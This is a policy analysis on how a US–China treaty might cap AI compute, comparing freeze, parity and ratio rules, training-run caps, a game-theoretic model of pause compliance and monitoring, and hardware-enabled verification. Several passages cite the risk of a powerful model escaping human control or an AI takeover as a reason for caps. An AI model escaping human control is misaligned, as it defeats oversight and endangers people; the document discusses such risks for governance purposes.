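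Neither measure counts the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres as China's, though Epoch AI notes that such renting is generally legal under American export controls. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) A treaty that based limits on declared holdings would give China a reason to admit to the smuggled chips, and perhaps to exaggerate their number.

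Without a treaty, the gap will probably widen. Epoch expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced compute as China in 2026 if China got no chips through exports or smuggling.

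The gap in models is harder to measure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique from 2026, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. On that estimate, China's models are closer to America's than one would expect from its chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, so a country with a tenth of the compute might be about that far behind if models depended only on chips.

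Anthropic, an American AI developer, attributes the closeness to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and "distillation attacks", which illicitly extract American companies' innovations. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Another likely reason is that much of the American compute stock is used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that organizations other than the leading developers use a large part of the world's AI compute.

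### Three things to cap, starting from 10 to 1

A treaty could cap the largest training run, the total stock of chips, or the growth of that stock. A training-run cap applies to each model separately, so it is naturally the same for every party. With caps on stock or growth, the parties must decide whether their limits should be equal or proportionate, as in other arms-control agreements.

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, a ratio between the two estimates above. The main rules would lead to these stocks:

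| Rule | United States | China | Gap | American stock per unit of Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal percentage cut of 50 per cent | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Equal percentage growth, after three doublings | 80 | 8 | 72 | 10 |
| Equal additions of 1 a year, after nine years | 19 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Present total divided by population | 2.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

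Whether a freeze is the best rule for the leader depends on what would happen without one. Suppose the United States starts with a stock of 10 and China with 1. If new chips went to the United States and China at 21 to 1, the low end of IFP's range, the United States would have 31 by the time China had 2. A freeze would spare China that relative decline. Britain similarly accepted naval parity in 1921 because it expected to do worse in a building race.

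The equal ceiling of 1 would require the United States to give up nine-tenths of its compute and China to give up none. Most of the loss would fall on civilians, since businesses and researchers use these chips every day, whereas scrapping tanks does very little harm to an economy. A higher ceiling would take less from the United States but would also restrain China less. At a ceiling of 10, the United States would have to stop building, while China could expand tenfold.

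Equal percentage growth keeps the ratio at 10, but three doublings widen the gap from 9 units to 72. If each country instead adds one unit a year, the gap stays at 9 and the ratio shrinks. After *n* years the ratio is (10 + *n*)/(1 + *n*), which falls to 5.5 after one year and 1.9 after nine, but never reaches 1. This rule would restrict the United States far more than China. If both stocks would otherwise grow to 2.5 times their size in the first year, the United States would add 1 unit instead of 15, and China 1 instead of 1.5.

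Permission to add compute is also of little use to a country that cannot get the chips. If Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output is right, China could not add as much compute as the United States every year unless foreign companies sold it chips. An equal limit on additions might therefore constrain only the United States, with China falling short of its allowance, unless the agreement included a promise to sell China chips.

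Any of these rules would have to count processing power instead of chips. Otherwise a country could obey a freeze and still increase its computing power by replacing each old chip with a faster one.

### Why an equal training-run cap leaves the leader ahead

An equal cap on the compute used to train each model bars both countries from building larger ones, but the country with more chips can still do more of everything the cap allows. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, lists three advantages of having more compute. The cap removes the first, training the most advanced systems, but not the other two, which are improving and running those systems at scale and doing the experiments that lead to more efficient methods.

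Suppose each unit is a million chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and doing useful work half the time. If a country put its whole stock into one model, it would reach the cap in the following times:

| Cap on one training run | China, 1 million chips | United States, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
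| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 231 days | 23 days |

At the lowest cap, both countries could train more models than they needed, so the American advantage would lie mainly in running them. With ten times as many chips, the United States could run ten times as many copies of the same model, which matters if the copies write software, search for security flaws or do scientific research. At the highest cap, only the United States could make much use of the equal limit, because China would need all its chips for most of a year to train one model of the largest permitted size.

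Experiments also weaken the cap over time. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and the country with more chips can run more experiments to find them. It would then have better models than its rival even though both stayed within the limit.

How useful an equal cap on training runs is depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If the fear is that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control, even one such model in any country would be dangerous, so the same maximum for everyone has a clear security purpose. Such a cap, like notice of a missile test, is equally useful whatever a country's size. If the fear is that one country will use AI to overpower another, their total stocks of compute matter more, and an equal cap on training runs leaves most of the imbalance in place.

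The two kinds of cap also affect different companies. A training-run cap would hardly affect a bank or a cloud provider that only runs existing models, while a compute stock cap could force it to give up chips.

### Proposed thresholds

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an early draft treaty in 2023. Its main provision was a worldwide cap on training runs, which would have banned any country from developing AI systems with more compute than an agreed threshold.

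The most detailed recent version comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. Their draft sets the same limits everywhere:

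| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| New training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Under these limits, nobody could again train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP respectively. The chip limit matches the training limits fairly well. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, assuming they do useful work half the time. Because better methods could still improve models below the threshold, the draft also restricts some AI research.

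The draft gives the United States and China equal standing as the first members of the council that would govern the agreement, but it does not require them to hold equal numbers of chips. Both would move their chips into monitored data centres, where they could keep running existing models, so a country with ten times the chips could still provide ten times as much AI service.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This applies only to the lead the United States might have built later, because the draft bans new training but lets companies use the models they already have. If American companies had better models when the ban took effect, Chinese companies could not legally train their own to match. The same rule would apply to both countries, but it would preserve an existing advantage, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty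 did. China could reasonably ask to catch up first, or to use the American models.

Proposals that limit how many chips the world makes are less common. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including this one. All eight include some form of chip production tracking or a register of where chips are, but only two include a cap on production.

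### Plan A: one ceiling that both countries raise

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about the next 14 years that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, and delay it until 2040.

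In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the plan's writing but is not listed as an author of it, describes how the limit would work. The two countries would first put almost all their AI chips into data centres that each lets the other inspect. Companies would then resume training under a ceiling on how capable their models may be, and both countries would raise the ceiling together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and spend years working on safety.

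The common ceiling applies to capability instead of training compute, so unlike a fixed compute limit, it doesn't become too loose as methods improve. But capability is much harder to measure, so regulators would have to judge whether a new model or technique went too far. In one episode from the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique, but their Chinese counterparts disagree. The two presidents argue, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts it too.

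The plan predicts that such disputes will end in bans on practices that most countries consider unsafe, with countries "weighted by bargaining clout". All countries would therefore face the same ceiling, but those with more clout would have more influence over how high it is set. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two governments would be putting their economies at each other's mercy with no agreed way to settle disputes. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, thought even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and would welcome a better one. The objection is strong because a smaller party usually gains more from fixed procedures than from bargaining.

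Plan A also changes the two countries' shares of compute. These figures come from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation:

| | United States | China | Other countries | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |

This change doesn't require anyone to scrap chips. Forethought calculates that the world's total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On those figures, American compute would grow more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. The leader loses most of its relative advantage while its own stock keeps growing, which is easier to accept than a 90% cut.

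The plan also limits economic growth. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would pull ahead by a further factor of nine in ten years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed how countries would hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute. A country that wanted more compute could buy permits from one that wanted less, but governments would still have to decide how many each country got to begin with.

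The plan is meant to restore the old ratio if the deal collapses. American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada, within reach of America's, so each side can destroy the other's new compute. Each side also keeps as much compute in storage as it had before the deal, so the ratio would return to 10 to 1. Because the concession is supposed to be reversible, the United States has a reason to let China catch up.

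### The argument over parity

The plan assumes that China would want such a deal because it is behind. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes the plan's description of the United States in 2029 as having "a significant advantage in compute which will compound the lead". Alexander says more bluntly that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that China would accept a pause that left its models a year behind. The commenter thought "they'd demand parity, or at least the right to build up to parity", and asked whether the United States would then have given up its whole lead. One of the plan's authors said it would not, because other countries could detect a secret project and such a project would have far fewer chips than the open ones. That reply addressed cheating but not parity, and the commenter responded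 with a simpler case. If everyone had to stop at the level of Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, China would presumably still build its own equivalent.

The reader was right about that, and the effect is intentional. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal should let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, which they would do naturally once the leaders slowed down and published their methods. Plan A therefore gives China parity in models and a much larger share of compute, though not an equal one.

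Forethought objects to this concession. If the deal ended and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be far better placed to win a new race than it is today. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, so it does not consider the objection decisive. But it would like a version that keeps more of the present balance.

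*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that China may not see itself as losing. China leads the United States in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, and it might not think an eight-month gap in models justifies accepting such intrusive inspections. The author from the AI Futures Project conceded that China's motive for a deal would weaken if it caught up, but added that the American motive would grow. In general, the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

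Both criticisms could be correct. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to methods and time to catch up, are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to China. The same conflict arose over naval ratios in 1934. It may be easier to resolve for AI, because each government also has reason to fear its own most advanced models. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons pose very little danger of this kind to the country that owns them.

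### Limits set by one side

The United States has tried to control how much compute other countries get without negotiating a treaty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy practically none, and most of the world was in a middle group with a cap for each country.

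Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim of the US AI Diffusion Rule was to keep the training of large models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The rule would also have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main provisions took effect.

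The basic cap for a country in the middle group was about 50,000 H100s over three years, whether the country was India, with about 1.45 billion people, or Iceland, with fewer than 400,000. The limit was therefore equal within the group, although the groups themselves were very unequal. The cap was so high for Iceland that it was almost meaningless, while it allowed India one chip for every 29,000 people.

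A January 2026 rule used a ratio instead. It let American companies apply to sell China some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that were less advanced than the newest ones. For each product, the processing power sold to China could not exceed half of that sold to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that sellers must also show that their exports would not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

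If this ratio applied to all new chips and China bought its full allowance, the United States might add 2 units a year and China 1. Starting from 10 units to 1, the United States would have 28 and China 10 after nine years. The real rule does much less for China because it leaves out the best chips, and the allowance for each product grows only while American customers keep buying that product. The Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 also set a limit that could move, but Germany had agreed to it, whereas China had no say in the American rule.

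IFP opposes such sales. It argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so imported chips would add to China's total rather than replace chips made there. If so, the sales narrow the gap while the United States gets no promise in return. A treaty could allow the same sales in exchange for inspections or a training-run cap.

### Four ways to set the shares

*Existing stock* is the easiest basis for the United States to accept. American companies paid for their chips, and a freeze or an equal percentage rule would let them keep their lead. Anthropic argues for preserving that lead, on the grounds that transformative AI may arrive by 2028 and that American export controls have worked. But those controls weaken the case for using existing stock as the baseline, because China has fewer chips partly as a result of the United States refusing to sell them. China could object that the baseline reflects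 American policy more than Chinese effort. Announcing the baseline date in advance would also encourage both countries to buy as many chips as possible before then.

*Parity* is simple and would recognise China as an equal, but equal compute would not mean equal power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the usual American focus on chips, leading models and cloud services makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it leaves out raw materials, communications networks and AI in everyday devices. An equal ceiling on compute would remove the largest American advantage without limiting China's advantages in manufacturing and electricity. American critics would complain, as Henry Jackson did about missile launchers, that the treaty counted the wrong thing.

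Caps proportional to *population* would allow China about four times as much compute as the United States. The best argument for them is that people increasingly use AI for medicine, education and ordinary work, so a fair share of compute might be an equal share per person. If the United States has 10 times as much compute as China, it has about 40 times as much per person. But population makes little sense as a military yardstick, because it would turn a large American lead into a large Chinese one. It would also entitle India to slightly more than China, so a bargain between two countries would become one among three.

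*Need* depends on what each country wants AI to do. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people (Chan 2026). A country with that aim needs many chips to run models but may not need the largest training runs. The United States could claim its own need, because its data centres serve customers worldwide, some of them Chinese.

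These needs are a reason to limit training and use separately. Both countries could accept the same cap on training runs, and each could be allowed enough compute to run permitted models for its own economy and foreign customers. China's allowance for running models could then grow faster than America's without letting either country train a more dangerous model. But the same chips can be used for both, so each government would have to know what the other's data centres were doing.

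## Whether unequal parties would sign and keep a compute cap

Knowing what the other side's data centres are doing helps a government only if it can respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much time two unequal countries would have during a pause in AI development, and how long the pause would be worth keeping.

### A pause in which chips accumulate

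The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, and picking up methods closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower has less to pick up as the gap shrinks, so if only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six.

If both countries stop making their models more capable but keep adding chips, the gap between their models stays the same while computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that began cheating after 12 months of the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

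Gan then asks whether the two countries would comply. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each of them, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, while the rival gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so a cheater escapes discovery for *w* months with probability e<sup>−mw</sup>. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

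2.5 ≥ 3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>)

This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
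|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, cooperation is worth less than racing, and the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring. Even before then, the countries might not comply, because racing remains a stable outcome in the model if each expects the other to race. Monitoring at the minimum level makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

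### What the date depends on

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries also match and verify their safety research, it lasts until month 25.5.

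Compute growth matters most for treaty design. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop falling. A cap on compute stock would therefore serve a military purpose alongside a pause in training by preserving the time available to respond.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the leader during the pause. In the same simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the final level of capability first. If only that final result mattered, the follower would have no winning move that needed to be deterred. The assumption makes more sense if a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

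The main example treats cheating by the leader more simply. The follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's chips accumulate too. If the follower's response time also shrinks, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

Finally, the threat to restart has to be believable. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. Because a race is so risky, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than start one. Cooperation becomes possible only at month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and ends at month 10.4.

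### When the follower has more compute

The agreement is harder to keep when the two countries are more alike. In these cases the follower stays six months behind but relies more on its own research, which does not slow down as the follower approaches the leader. The compute shares follow from the square-root assumption.

| Follower's research speed relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
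|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

With equal compute, deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Cooperation cannot start at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, the countries need a response time of only 3.45 months, so an agreement can start. By Gan's formula, however, the agreement would last only about five months.

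The main example therefore describes a much weaker follower than China. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute falls between the second and third rows, where cooperation lasts from 2.5 to 8 months. The model is too rough to predict how long a real treaty would last, but it shows a drawback of parity. Letting China build up to an equal ceiling would recognise it as an equal, but would also leave the United States less time to respond to a secret advance.

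If the two countries were equal in models as well as chips, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead. The result then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of progress is enough, cooperation never starts, but if it takes 12 months of progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

### Who should accept the inspectors

A party with more compute could be monitored more, just as the 1990 conventional forces treaty based inspection quotas on holdings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a hypothetical future in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost any remote job. China fears that the system will lead to much more powerful ones and threatens war. The two governments then agree to slow American development,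 with most of the monitoring in the United States because China has so little compute. In return for letting the United States keep its lead, China might get access to the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

It makes sense to scale the monitoring of declared chips to the size of each country's stock. If a forbidden project needed 100,000 chips, it would take 1 per cent of an American stock of ten million but 10 per cent of a Chinese stock of one million, so the diversion would be much easier to miss in an American count. Inspectors would also have to cover more sites in the United States than in China.

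It makes less sense for secret sites, where the size of the declared stock is irrelevant. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling new chips, supervising known chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as smaller amounts of compute became dangerous. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, a site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts. Twenty such sites could work together on one model, and a government could probably afford the extra cost.

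Ownership records also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other small or unknown owners.

A treaty could scale routine inspections to each country's declared chips but give both countries the same right to demand a visit to a suspicious site. Gan's model supports this division because, although the follower has fewer chips to inspect, its possible breakout determines how much monitoring the agreement needs after the pause begins.

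### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors might have less to do if the chips enforced the limits. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove how a company had used the chip, or block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a training run above a certain size.

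An equal cap on training runs suits enforcement through special chips because every chip can carry the same rule. A cap on a country's total compute does not need special chips. Aarne and Petrie think tracking chips from the factory to the data centre would be enough.

Both countries would have to trust the hardware. If American engineers designed it, China could suspect a hidden way to switch off Chinese data centres. One solution is to use two control processors, one from each country, and shut the chip down if their answers differ. Each country could then rely on its own processor. Aarne and Petrie hope the security system would be cheap enough, compared with the chip it protects, to make the added cost of duplication acceptable.

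Rules built into chips would be harder to abandon suddenly than a promise to allow inspections. But if one country found a way around them, it could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and then refuse to approve a change in the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, since the rival could respond as soon as it discovered the violation.

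The technology is also unfinished. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. In the meantime, inspectors could count chips and install cameras. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, which hampers large training runs but leaves the chips usable for answering users' questions.

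### Better methods under an equal cap and under a ratio

Inspectors and special chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with the permitted compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested how much a compute cap would slow such discoveries. It catalogued 36 technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, it estimated the operations and hardware used in the original paper's experiments.

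About half of the 36 advances would have been possible under very strict caps. One cap limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limited researchers to hardware equivalent to eight H100s. Nine of the advances needed hardly any operations because they made existing calculations run faster without changing the result. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

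The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and most work inside closed companies, so the research used more compute than estimated, but researchers under a cap would waste less. Among advances that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used is also growing about 2.5-fold each year. If the trend continues, the typical advance of this kind will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028, and caps could then have more effect.

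Barnett's result favors a follower, because a country that can do useful research with eight chips is not held back much by having a tenth as many chips as its rival. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that some advances are worth more to whoever has more compute. They compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

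Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two such scale-dependent changes account for most of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023. Their experiments used very small models, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does not measure whether gains grow with the compute budget and leaves that to future work.

If these gains do depend on scale, an equal training-run cap is better for the follower than a ratio. Under an equal cap, both countries can use a new method at the same maximum scale and get the same benefit, though the leader can still run more experiments and may find the method earlier. Suppose instead that the treaty allows the leader's largest training run to be ten times the follower's. If a new method makes the leader's run ten times as efficient and the follower's only five times, the 10-to-1 ratio in compute becomes 20 to 1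 in effective compute.

### Why the leader might refuse

*AI Dialogue with China*, by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, advises the United States to talk but not to sign binding limits. Written shortly before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, it argues that treaties constrain the countries that obey them and help those that do not. It cites Japan's departure from the naval treaties and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after Moscow signed the 1972 ban. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that legal research looks the same as illegal research.

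The two cases are weaker than R Street suggests. Japan gave two years' notice, and the United States had spent much of the treaty period building fewer ships than it was allowed. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so it supports verification more than it counts against signing. Compute can also serve much as tonnage did, because inspectors can count chips. But R Street is right that inspectors could not easily tell which research was legal, and Barnett's findings make this a serious problem.

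Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a different reason to wait. It argues that safety talks with China work best when the United States is far ahead, and that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. It calls for tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models, and predicts that these measures could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects more compute to produce better methods, which would widen the lead further.

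Gan's model partly supports this. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3. Either change would give the United States more time to respond to cheating. In the simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which reduces it to 27.

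The treaty is more valuable when a longer pause is needed. The leader cannot safely stop alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its most advanced system. If the follower's programme remains dangerous after that, the risk with the same pause is 79 per cent.

A larger lead can also make an agreement less attractive to both sides. Aarne and Petrie's simple test shows why the leader might lose interest. They give the present balance a value of 1, winning a race a value of 1.5, and losing or catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country should keep the agreement as long as its chance of winning by breaking the agreement first is less than about 74 per cent.

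That condition is easier to meet between equals. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.2 from breaking the agreement, compared with 1 from complying. Complying would be the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 26 per cent. A leader that thinks the danger is small and victory nearly certain therefore has little reason to sign, and persuading it would require better evidence of the danger.

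### Why the follower might refuse

The follower has to consider what the leader will be able to do later. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a promise by the leader to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping compute or sharing its best models, and a promise to keep its technological lead but not threaten other countries' security, particularly their nuclear deterrents. The leader would prefer to promise only not to threaten others, because it gives up less that way. But unforeseen technologies could make that promise worthless after the follower has fallen too far behind to object, so the follower would prefer that the leader preserve the balance of power.

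This gives China a reason to bargain early, while its existing military and economic strength still gives it leverage. It also gives China a reason to reject a permanent ratio, because a fixed share of compute would write its inferior position into a treaty, and the leader might gain more from new methods than the ratio implied.

A large American lead could also make China a less reliable partner, even though it gives the United States more time to respond. If the leader can expect 60 per cent of strategic control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. In Gan's model, cooperation then ends at month 2.9.

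Paying the follower or giving it access to models could offset this. Under Gan's formulas, paying a compliant follower 0.12, about 6 per cent of what cooperation is worth to it, would extend that agreement from month 2.9 to about month 11. The leader would still be better off than in a race. The payment works best if it stops when the follower cheats, so ongoing access to models would be more useful than one large transfer at the start.

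China might still refuse if inspections exposed military secrets or if American firms controlled the equipment. Using components from both sides could address the concern about control. The concern about secrecy is harder to address, because even an inspector who only counts chips learns where they are.

### Exit, relaxation and new ratios

A government that might refuse a permanent limit could accept one it can review. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. These treaties had rules for withdrawal, but none listed specific achievements that would end the whole agreement because its purpose had been met.

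Finke recommends an initial treaty term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover loss of human control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. An expiry date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies might spend the final months preparing to race.

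A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest that a leading data centre has been built so far, and has in mind the case where a country outside the treaty suddenly starts to catch up. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties. It may be enough for a leader whose rival needs 12 months to catch up, but a rival with equal compute needs only 4.4 months. A longer notice period would suit parties that were closer in compute.

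The cap would also need regular review because better methods get more performance from the same compute. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run at an unchanged cap would match one that needed about 240 times as much compute at the start. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gain may be much smaller at small scales, but the parties might still have to lower the cap to keep its effect the same.

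Ratios between countries could change at the same reviews. A treaty might start near existing stocks, to satisfy the United States, and raise China's share in steps. The parties would have to decide in advance what happens if a review fails. If the old ratio continues, the United States can keep its advantage by refusing to agree. If the limits expire, either country can end the treaty by blocking a new ratio. In the Balkans, a 5:2:2 ratio would apply automatically if talks failed, and this largely decided the outcome because parties that liked the ratio could wait for it.

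Chips with built-in rules would not remove this problem. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and every major party must approve the next set. If negotiations fail, a smaller number of parties can extend the old rules. With only two parties, an extension needs either one signature or both. If one is enough, the party that prefers the old ratio can keep it. If both are needed, each party can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

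If the original treaty included a schedule for raising China's share of compute, the two governments would not have to renegotiate at every step. The increases could happen automatically unless both governments agreed to stop, but only after inspectors had met agreed standards for counting chips and finding undeclared sites. The inspection requirement would matter because each increase in China's compute shortens the time available to detect a violation and respond to it.
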